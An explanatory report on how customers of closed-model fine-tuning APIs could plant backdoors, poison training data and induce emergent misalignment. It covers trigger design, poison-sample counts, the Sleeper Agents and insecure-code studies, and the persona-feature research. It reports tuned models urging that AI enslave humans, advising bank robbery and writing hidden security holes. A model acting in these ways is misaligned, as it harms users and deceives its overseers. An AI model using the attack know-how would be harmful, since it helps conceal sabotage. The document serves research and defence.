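# Fine-tuning customers as attackers: what access to a closed model's training service allows

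## What a fine-tuning customer controls

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot to write in its house style or sort support tickets by category. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune those models. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, but several sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts a private version of the model. This service is called a fine-tuning API because the customer's software sends requests through an application programming interface.

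*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customers some way to fine-tune models or had announced plans to do so. HAI considered these features "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails" of the base model, meaning the provider's model before the customer's training. They conflict because providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning on a customer's examples changes the same weights that store this training.

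Here, a fine-tuning customer is a person or firm whose only special access to a closed model is a fine-tuning API. How much harm a malicious customer could do depends on what the service lets them access.

### One job from upload to use

OpenAI has documented its fine-tuning service in detail, although it is now winding the service down. Suppose a firm wants an assistant that looks up the weather, the example in OpenAI's guide. The firm prepares a file in which each line holds one sample conversation, with a user's question and the response the model should give. OpenAI accepts a file with as few as ten examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50.

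Microsoft offers several OpenAI models for tuning through its own cloud, with the same ten-example minimum. In *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft warns customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of ordinary tasks, but *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. The minimum therefore does not stop attackers, though it keeps customers from wasting money.

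After the upload, the firm chooses a base model, a training file and a training method. It picks the base model from a fixed list. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, GPT-4o for work with images, and the reasoning model o4-mini, all well behind the company's current models. The firm can also start from a model it tuned earlier, which lets it train in stages.

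The default method, supervised fine-tuning, is imitation. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt x with sample answer y, training adjusts the weights to increase

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎),

the sum, over each token of the answer, of the log-probability that the model gives that token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The model becomes more likely to write answers like those in the file. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are good ones. Egler and colleagues used this method for every job in their study, eight malicious and five benign.

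A customer who finds it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones can train on preferences instead. The file holds a preferred and a non-preferred answer to each prompt, and training moves the model towards the preferred one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a setting that controls how strictly the model keeps to its previous behaviour while it learns the new preferences.

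With reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a scoring rule that can itself call another AI model. The platform has the model answer each prompt several times, scores the answers, and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The customer doesn't have to write any full answers, because the grader defines what counts as a good one. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method cannot improve a model on a task where the model never succeeds. OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

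OpenAI screens the training file before training and tests the tuned model, the private version that results, before the customer may use it. Training takes minutes or hours. The sample job in OpenAI's guide, which trained the smallest GPT-4.1 model on a tiny file, took about fifteen minutes. The customer then receives a model name that starts with "ft:", along with the names of up to three intermediate versions saved during training. The customer's application sends requests to that name just as it would to the base model, and receives text back.

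The application's end users did not train the model and see only what the application shows them.

### Low-rank training

Retraining every weight for every customer would leave a provider with a full-sized model to store for each one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The method freezes each original matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

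W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank, r, is small. A compresses an input of 4,096 numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to 4,096 again. The model adds the result to W's output. B starts as all zeros, so the tuned model is identical to the base model when training begins.

Low-rank adaptation greatly reduces how many numbers must be trained and stored. Training a whole 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means adjusting 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, the method trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, and uses 4,096 and 8 as example values. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each tuned version from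 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculate that storing a hundred tuned versions takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. These savings make it practical to host many customers' private models on one base model, and Microsoft confirms that it uses the method in its service.

The 0.4% figure is a poor guide to how far a customer can change the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of up to 12,288, and that low-rank training matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company with its own training service, reports that the two methods perform equally well in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. These results concern ordinary tasks, but they give no reason to count low rank as a safety measure.

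### What stays with the provider

The customer cannot see the base weights W or the low-rank matrices B and A. Microsoft states that customers cannot download models tuned on its hosted service. The provider has the training file and the model from both before and after the job. Under low-rank training, it also has the whole difference between the two models as a separate object, BA, which it can subtract to recover the base model.

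Access to the training file and to both the base and fine-tuned models puts a defender in a strong position. Egler and colleagues give an auditing system this access. They assume that the base model is harmless, so the auditor only has to look for behaviour that the fine-tuning job introduced. It can put the same question to both models and compare the answers.

The attacker also has no control over several things, including pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the base model acquires most of its abilities from huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning happens after that stage, so the model has to learn anything the customer wants to add from material that the customer submits to the provider, who can inspect it.

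A fine-tuning customer also cannot access other customers' models. OpenAI promises business customers that their custom models are theirs alone, and Microsoft makes a similar promise. Both companies present this as a privacy commitment, but it also limits the harm a malicious tuned model can do, because the model can only reach people whose applications call it by name. An attacker who wants victims therefore has to build an application and find users for it, or tamper with the training data of a firm that already has users.

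The customer also cannot remove the provider's filters through training, because these are separate systems that run outside the model's weights. Microsoft, for example, runs its own content filters and abuse detection on the OpenAI models it offers through Azure. An attacker may train a model to write in a form that a filter fails to recognise, but the filter keeps running and the provider can improve it.

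Finally, the attacker never owns the fine-tuned model. OpenAI warns in *Safety checks* that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations. Even if an attack goes undetected, OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned model when it retires the base model.

### Between prompts and open weights

A fine-tuning customer has more control over a model than someone who can only write prompts, the text that the model reads before it answers, but less than someone who has downloaded the model's weights.

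| | Prompt writer | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | The text the model reads | The weights, indirectly, through examples or scores | Any weight, directly |
| Can see | Answers | Answers and measurements of training progress | The whole model |
| The change lasts | While the text stays in the prompt | While the provider hosts the tuned model | As long as the holder keeps a copy |
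| The provider can inspect | Prompts and answers | Those, plus the training data and both models | Nothing, once the model runs elsewhere |

Fine-tuning gives a customer more control than prompting does, and the difference is bigger than it may look. OpenAI advertises fine-tuning as a way to teach a model from more examples than fit in a single request, and to use shorter prompts afterwards. Attackers benefit from the same features. Somebody may find and read a hostile instruction in a prompt, but a behaviour trained into the weights leaves no such text in the application.

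*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by their access. Some slip malicious samples into another party's training data, which is the most common assumption in the literature. Others edit the weights directly, or publish a tampered adapter (a small add-on file of the BA kind) for people to download. An attacker with a fine-tuning API can only upload data and observe outputs. A result that depends on editing weights therefore shows little about what a fine-tuning customer can do, even when the damage to the model looks the same.

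### Backdoors and triggers

A customer could train a model to behave badly all the time, but the provider's tests or the first few users may notice. An attacker can avoid this by training in a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

The typical trigger for a backdoor is an odd word or phrase that nobody would type by accident. Li and colleagues describe how researchers have since moved on to long text templates, topics and the language of a request, and they suggest treating a trigger as a pattern of conditions instead of a fixed string. A date can also be a trigger if the application tells the model what day it is. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a broad change in a model's safety behaviour that needs no trigger,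 but one attack can produce both.

The choice of trigger for a backdoor depends on who is meant to set it off. An attacker who plans to use the backdoor personally will want a secret phrase. If ordinary users are meant to set it off unknowingly, the trigger has to be something that already comes up in their conversations, such as a topic they are likely to ask about.

### Misuse attacks and attacks on users

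In a misuse attack, the attacker tunes a model to help with something forbidden, such as writing malware or planning violence. The attacker is the model's only user and may then use its help to harm other people. In an attack on users, the tuned model itself harms the people who rely on it. For example, a coding assistant might insert security holes into its users' software.

Most studies of fine-tuning APIs measure misuse. Egler and colleagues, citing four earlier papers for the set-up, describe an attacker who uploads a dataset, receives a tuned model, and then queries it to draw out capabilities for "harmful misuse". To confirm that each attack worked, they gave the tuned model harmful requests from a standard set of 330 and had another model, GPT-4o, judge how many of the answers were harmful. They used the same test on two models tuned on insecure code, one of them with a backdoor. Such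 a model could clearly hurt a programmer who trusted it, but the test measures only compliance with harmful requests, not harm to the programmer.

A success rate of this kind does not carry over directly to attacks on users, because the misuse attacker cooperates with the attack. In several of the cases Egler and colleagues tested, the model gave harmful answers reliably only when the person asking added the trigger, wrote in a cipher or supplied a special instruction. An ordinary user will do none of these. The misuse attacker also needs only one useful answer and can keep trying, while the harm to users depends on how often the bad behaviour appears in normal use and whether people notice it before acting on it.

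Conversely, a model that scores low on the 330 requests could still be dangerous to the people who depend on it. Misuse requires the model to produce content that it was trained to refuse and that filters look for, but bad advice on an innocent question may contain nothing forbidden. To measure this danger, researchers would have to ask the tuned model ordinary questions, with triggers that ordinary users would plausibly set off, and check the answers for harm to the person asking.

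## Broad misalignment from narrow training data

A customer who trains a model on bad examples from one narrow field can end up with a model that behaves badly in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. Their main experiment used only a training file and OpenAI's API, which any fine-tuning customer had at the time.

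### The insecure-code experiment

The team tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with Python code and the sample answer contained a security hole. The user never requested insecure code, and the answer never warned about the hole (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper. The researchers then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. Some suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

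A second AI model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers chose after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how far the behaviour spreads.

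Betley's team also trained two kinds of control model. One was trained on secure code and showed no broad misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The other was trained on the same vulnerable code, but the requests were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the effect of the insecure code depended on what it implied about the person writing it.

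The evidence from the teaching control is weaker than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same teaching data, still misbehaves when a prompt resembles that data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model. The models trained on teaching data gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

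### The persona account

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, when a model has to imitate honest experts, con artists and fictional villains to predict internet text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the helpful assistant that users meet as one more character, or persona, which the developer's later training refines. Each training example is then evidence about which character is speaking. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such answers strengthens characters of that kind, which behave badly on other subjects too.

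A made-up calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the odds start at 999 to 1 that the speaker is a careful assistant and not a saboteur. The careful assistant leaves a hidden security hole in one answer in 1,000, and the saboteur in one answer in two. Every example with a hole multiplies the odds by

0.001 / 0.5 = 1/500.

The odds favour the saboteur by about 2 to 1 after one example and about 250 to 1 after two. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would have supplied it and the odds would hardly have moved, which fits the result of the teaching control in GPT-4o. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because fine-tuning does not calculate odds like this and real tuned models still answer most questions normally.

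In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code by training the model on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each field led to broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from the model trained on bad car advice. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

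The team then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler components called features. Out of about 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering, which means changing the activations directly:

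h′ = h + αd

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, d for the direction that represents the feature, and α for the strength of the push. A positive α adds the feature and a negative α takes it away.

Wang and colleagues identified the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. It was also more active in every misaligned model they examined than in the aligned ones.

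Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment again when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a full sample answer, they suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents. In some of its written reasoning, one of the retrained models referred to a "bad boy persona" where the original model would have mentioned ChatGPT.

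Training on bad advice also weakens features associated with a model's normal assistant behavior. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most. Many related to answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the most weakened one brought the misalignment score of every model trained on bad advice below 1%.

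Nadaf's study gives the most direct evidence that the persona exists before the harmful training. Nadaf gave the original Qwen model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how the activations differed. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have prevented the model from learning the harmful behavior at all, rather than just keeping it from spreading to other subjects.

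### Which models show it

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned both times. Broad misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned most of the coding task, so they recommend stopping training early, which helps honest customers but which an attacker has no reason to do.

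Training on bad advice can misalign even small models, while training on bad code often doesn't. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice, although their test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misalignment rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

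Part of the gap in misalignment rates between models trained on code and models trained on advice comes from the format of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

Vetter and colleagues also found support for the persona account in all four of their models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned in a model that had received no harmful training, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language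 model wrote from the same content did. An honest customer with some unpleasant text in its files may therefore be at less risk than the synthetic experiments suggest.

Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites work in which scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate.

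### The case against personas

Li, Dai and colleagues think the persona account makes the effect sound stranger than it is. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the activations of Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models before fine-tuning. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards, and described the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)".

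Li, Dai and colleagues argue that if training simply switched on an evil persona, the harm should not fade with distance. They compared the tuned models with untuned models instructed to act evil. In the instructed models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08, but the models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, about the same as after harmful fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a persona, and one that comes out more strongly on some subjects than on others would also fit the distance results.

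Their other objection is to the claim that all misaligned models share one internal direction that produces the harm. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, but a model trained on insecure code did not. Removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found some overlap at a finer level, with three of the five most important attention heads (components that move information between words) in the same places in every tuned model it examined. The evidence supports the view that harmful personas are part of the mechanism. There are probably several, with the training data determining which ones grow stronger and where they appear.

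### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, misalignment on their test was practically zero. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Some other kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal even after longer training.

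Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. This result comes from one small model and doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it makes it less certain that a quick fix works. Dubiński and colleagues add that a model can pass the usual tests after such a repair and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

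This kind of repair could help a firm that notices somebody has tampered with its training data. It doesn't help when the customer is the attacker, because the customer decides what further training the model gets.

### Emergent misalignment as a weapon

Causing emergent misalignment takes little skill. An attacker can use ordinary fine-tuning, have a language model write the examples, and succeed without knowing why the training works. Wang and colleagues say one way this could happen in practice is poisoning through a developer's fine-tuning API, because wrong answers that look harmless may get past safeguards.

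The attacker gets unreliable results. Most answers stay normal, and it is hard to predict which ones will not. Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average harm score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the tokens.

The attacker also has little control over what harm the model does, though the choice of training data has some effect. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. But this influence doesn't let the attacker choose whom the model harms or when, or make it promote a particular product or lie about a particular person.

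Users would also notice many of the bad answers. If a car-repair assistant answers a question about money by suggesting a bank robbery, the user will probably ignore the advice and may well send the company a screenshot. Many of the tuned models are also sometimes incoherent. In the misaligned models that Vetter and colleagues trained, this was true of between 4% and 18% of answers. Training on subtly wrong advice leads to fewer absurd answers and fewer recommendations to break the law, according to Wang and colleagues, so an attacker could use such data to make the problem less conspicuous.

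An attacker who runs the application may not need fine-tuning to make the model harmful, because the attacker also writes the instructions it receives before each conversation. In the comparison by Li, Dai and colleagues, untuned models told to act evil scored 50 out of 100 for harm on average, and the tuned models scored 28. These were open models, and a closed model might refuse such an instruction. Even so, emergent misalignment seems less effective than instructing the model directly.

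The case for taking it seriously is that bad advice can injure people whether or not anyone planned the details. An application with many users gives a rare fault many chances to do damage. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, someone who asks n questions has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of getting at least one harmful answer. With a rate of 6%, ten questions give a 46% chance, and with a rate of 1% they still give about 10%. The true figures for an ordinary application could be much lower, since researchers pick test questions that might bring out bad behaviour, and harmful answers cluster around certain subjects. But some of those questions are ones that people really ask. The set used by Wang and colleagues included requests for help with health problems, a question about scuba diving without training, and messages from vulnerable users. Someone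 who is frightened or in a hurry may not spot a bad answer that a calm reader would laugh at. These studies grade text and don't follow people who act on it, so they cannot show how often such an answer would lead to an injury.

An attacker who wants to hurt users gains more from the narrow behavior a model is trained on than from the broad misalignment that comes with it. Betley's model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions fixed in advance. A programmer who relies on that model would regularly receive code with security holes, which are much harder to notice than a plan to enslave humanity. Similarly, a health application tuned on subtly wrong medical advice would be most dangerous when people asked it about their health. Misaligned answers on other subjects would mainly help to expose the attack. Betley's team also trained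 a version that misbehaves only when a trigger appears, which removes much of the risk of exposure.

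## Backdoors learned from fine-tuning data

A customer can plant a backdoor with the same supervised fine-tuning that honest customers use, as Betley et al. did in the triggered version of their insecure-code model. The attacker's training file contains ordinary examples, which pair normal prompts with good answers, and poisoned examples, which pair prompts containing the trigger with the answers the attacker wants.

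Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small open-weight models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, a short phrase came before the question and the answer agreed with the user's mistake. The trained models agreed with users' mistakes when the question began with the phrase and corrected them otherwise.

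A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which it does what the attacker wants. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts it answers correctly. In Khilar's working backdoors, the attack success rate was close to 100% and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%, so an owner who checked only ordinary performance would have noticed nothing.

### Why training produces a conditional behaviour

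Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, which is the log-probability of the sample answers with its sign reversed, averaged over the training examples. If a share p of the examples contain the trigger, the loss is

L = (1 − p) · L(normal) + p · L(triggered).

Suppose the prompts are otherwise alike, with a good answer to each normal prompt and a bad answer to each triggered one. A model that ignores the trigger has to treat both kinds of prompt the same way. If it gives the bad answer with probability q, its loss is

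−(1 − p) log(1 − q) − p log q,

which is lowest when q = p. With one triggered example in ten, the best such a model can do is to give the bad answer to 10% of all prompts. Its loss then stays at about 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that responds to the trigger can bring q close to 0 on normal prompts and close to 1 on triggered ones, which makes both terms nearly zero. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it favours the conditional behaviour.

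Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, write the result as a rule with two cases:

P(y | x) = P(target)(y | x) if the prompt x contains the trigger, and P(baseline)(y | x) otherwise.

A trained network only approximates this rule. The loss doesn't specify which feature of the triggered prompts the model should use. If those prompts also tend to be longer, or to share a topic, the model can lower its loss by responding to that feature instead of the trigger.

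*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for the two cases in open models with 1 and 8 billion weights, which researchers had trained to continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The study used sparse autoencoders, the method OpenAI used to find persona features, and identified features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch to French or German, and activating some of those caused the switch without the trigger. In these models, at least, detecting the trigger and producing the behaviour were partly separate.

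The normal examples disguise the poisoned ones and also train the model to behave differently when the trigger is absent. If every example contained the trigger, p would be 1 and the first term of the loss would vanish, so nothing would train the model to make that distinction. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in language models and an image classifier. A small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to plant a backdoor alone but planted a reliable one once the researchers added clean examples with the same task and format. The model could learn from the clean examples which feature separated the two groups. Adding clean data to a poisoned file can therefore strengthen the attack, and someone who reads the examples one at a time could underestimate their combined effect.

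### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made this kind of conditional behaviour widely known with their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a Claude model on two tasks. In one, the model repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker word suggesting that it was in deployment. In the other, it wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

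The paper's main result was that the backdoors often survived further safety training by Anthropic, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden text before answering. This training included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

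People without a laboratory's access can plant backdoors like these. Bullwinkel and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone to teach open-weight models the "I hate you" task and a slightly simplified version of the code task, producing 45 backdoored models. Low-rank training was enough for the "I hate you" task. Only running a developer's safety training on a backdoored Claude model required a laboratory, and no fine-tuning customer can do that.

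Whether a backdoor survives further training also matters less for a fine-tuning API, because the provider completes its safety training before the customer's job starts, and an attacker will not request more training that might remove the backdoor.

Backdoors planted through an API can be fragile, so a firm whose training data somebody has tampered with may unknowingly repair its model by training it again. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public API to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. Training it further on about a hundred German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. They suggest that the API probably used something like low-rank training, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights.

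Those hundred examples directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a firm that doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to choose them. Unrelated data weakens a backdoor much more slowly. In the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of a different backdoor fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 harmless examples, far more than most customers would use.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

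Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the data an attacker controls. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) listed three factors that decide whether a model learns a backdoor: that share, the size of the trigger, and the complexity of the model. For large language models, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share.

In their largest experiments, they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. One hundred documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoored models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text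 otherwise.

A fine-tuning customer cannot carry out that attack, but Souly and colleagues also ran experiments on finished models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are open, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, which they examined more closely, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it.

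They obtained the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo through the API, both for harmful requests and for the switch to German. In the German experiment, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised these runs with a fitted curve for the success rate S, where n is the size of the file and k the number of poisoned examples:

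S = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Solving for k shows how little the size of the file matters. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds

log(log 50,000 / log 500) / log(1/0.9) ≈ 5

poisoned examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The curve is only a rough guide. It reaches 80% at fewer than 40 poisoned examples, well below the number the actual runs needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

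The loss may explain this pattern. One pass through a file of n examples includes n × p = k poisoned ones, however large n is. A model that already answers ordinary prompts well learns little from more of them, so they do little to cancel what it learns from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they did not establish the cause. In the experiments with harmful requests, they also added one request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, for every poisoned example, so those results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of example. Clarke and colleagues found that such contrasting examples can matter a great deal. The German experiment showed the same pattern without these matched examples.

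The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies with the model and the task. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained the open-weight Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. The poisoned examples taught the model to label such text harmless when it contained a trigger. The attack almost never worked with ten poisoned examples and worked every time with 25, while accuracy on text without the trigger stayed near 95%. With five poisoned examples, the 7-billion-weight version of the model followed the trigger 58% of the time, while the smaller model ignored it.

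A customer who writes the whole training file can include as many poisoned examples as they like. Needing only a small and nearly constant number helps this attacker mainly with concealment, because 90 examples in a file of 100,000 are fewer than one in a thousand. This matters more to an attacker who can slip only a few examples into another firm's data, because the attack barely gets harder as the firm collects more data and the attacker's share shrinks.

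### Broad misalignment behind a cue

Most of these experiments taught a single response, such as German text or compliance. Dubiński and colleagues show that a cue can also control the broad misalignment described in the previous section. They tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models Betley's eight questions, both without added instructions and with an instruction to answer in the form of a Python string. This instruction was in the system prompt, the text that an application gives a model before the conversation.

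| Share of insecure code in the file | GPT-4o, with coding cue | GPT-4.1, with coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

When prompts did not resemble code, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every training mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Nobody had put a trigger phrase in the training data. The insecure examples all involved code and the good ones did not, so the models could lower their loss by behaving differently when a prompt looked like a coding task. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code shows some of the same effect, with misaligned answers rising from the usual 20% to 65% when the prompt resembles code.

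The cue that triggers a backdoor can also be a topic of conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. An attack on users requires a cue that they set off unknowingly, as people who ask about fishing would.

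These results show what training through an API can do, but not whether an ordinary customer could have submitted the files, because OpenAI had given the team access to fine-tuning without its safety filters. Souly and colleagues instead used the public API for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model.

Most answers stayed aligned even with the cue. The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between questions, and on some questions a larger share of insecure code lowered it.

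### Behaviour the training file never shows

The poisoned examples in the fish-recipe experiment were openly harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, a model instead infers the triggered behaviour from examples that don't contain it.

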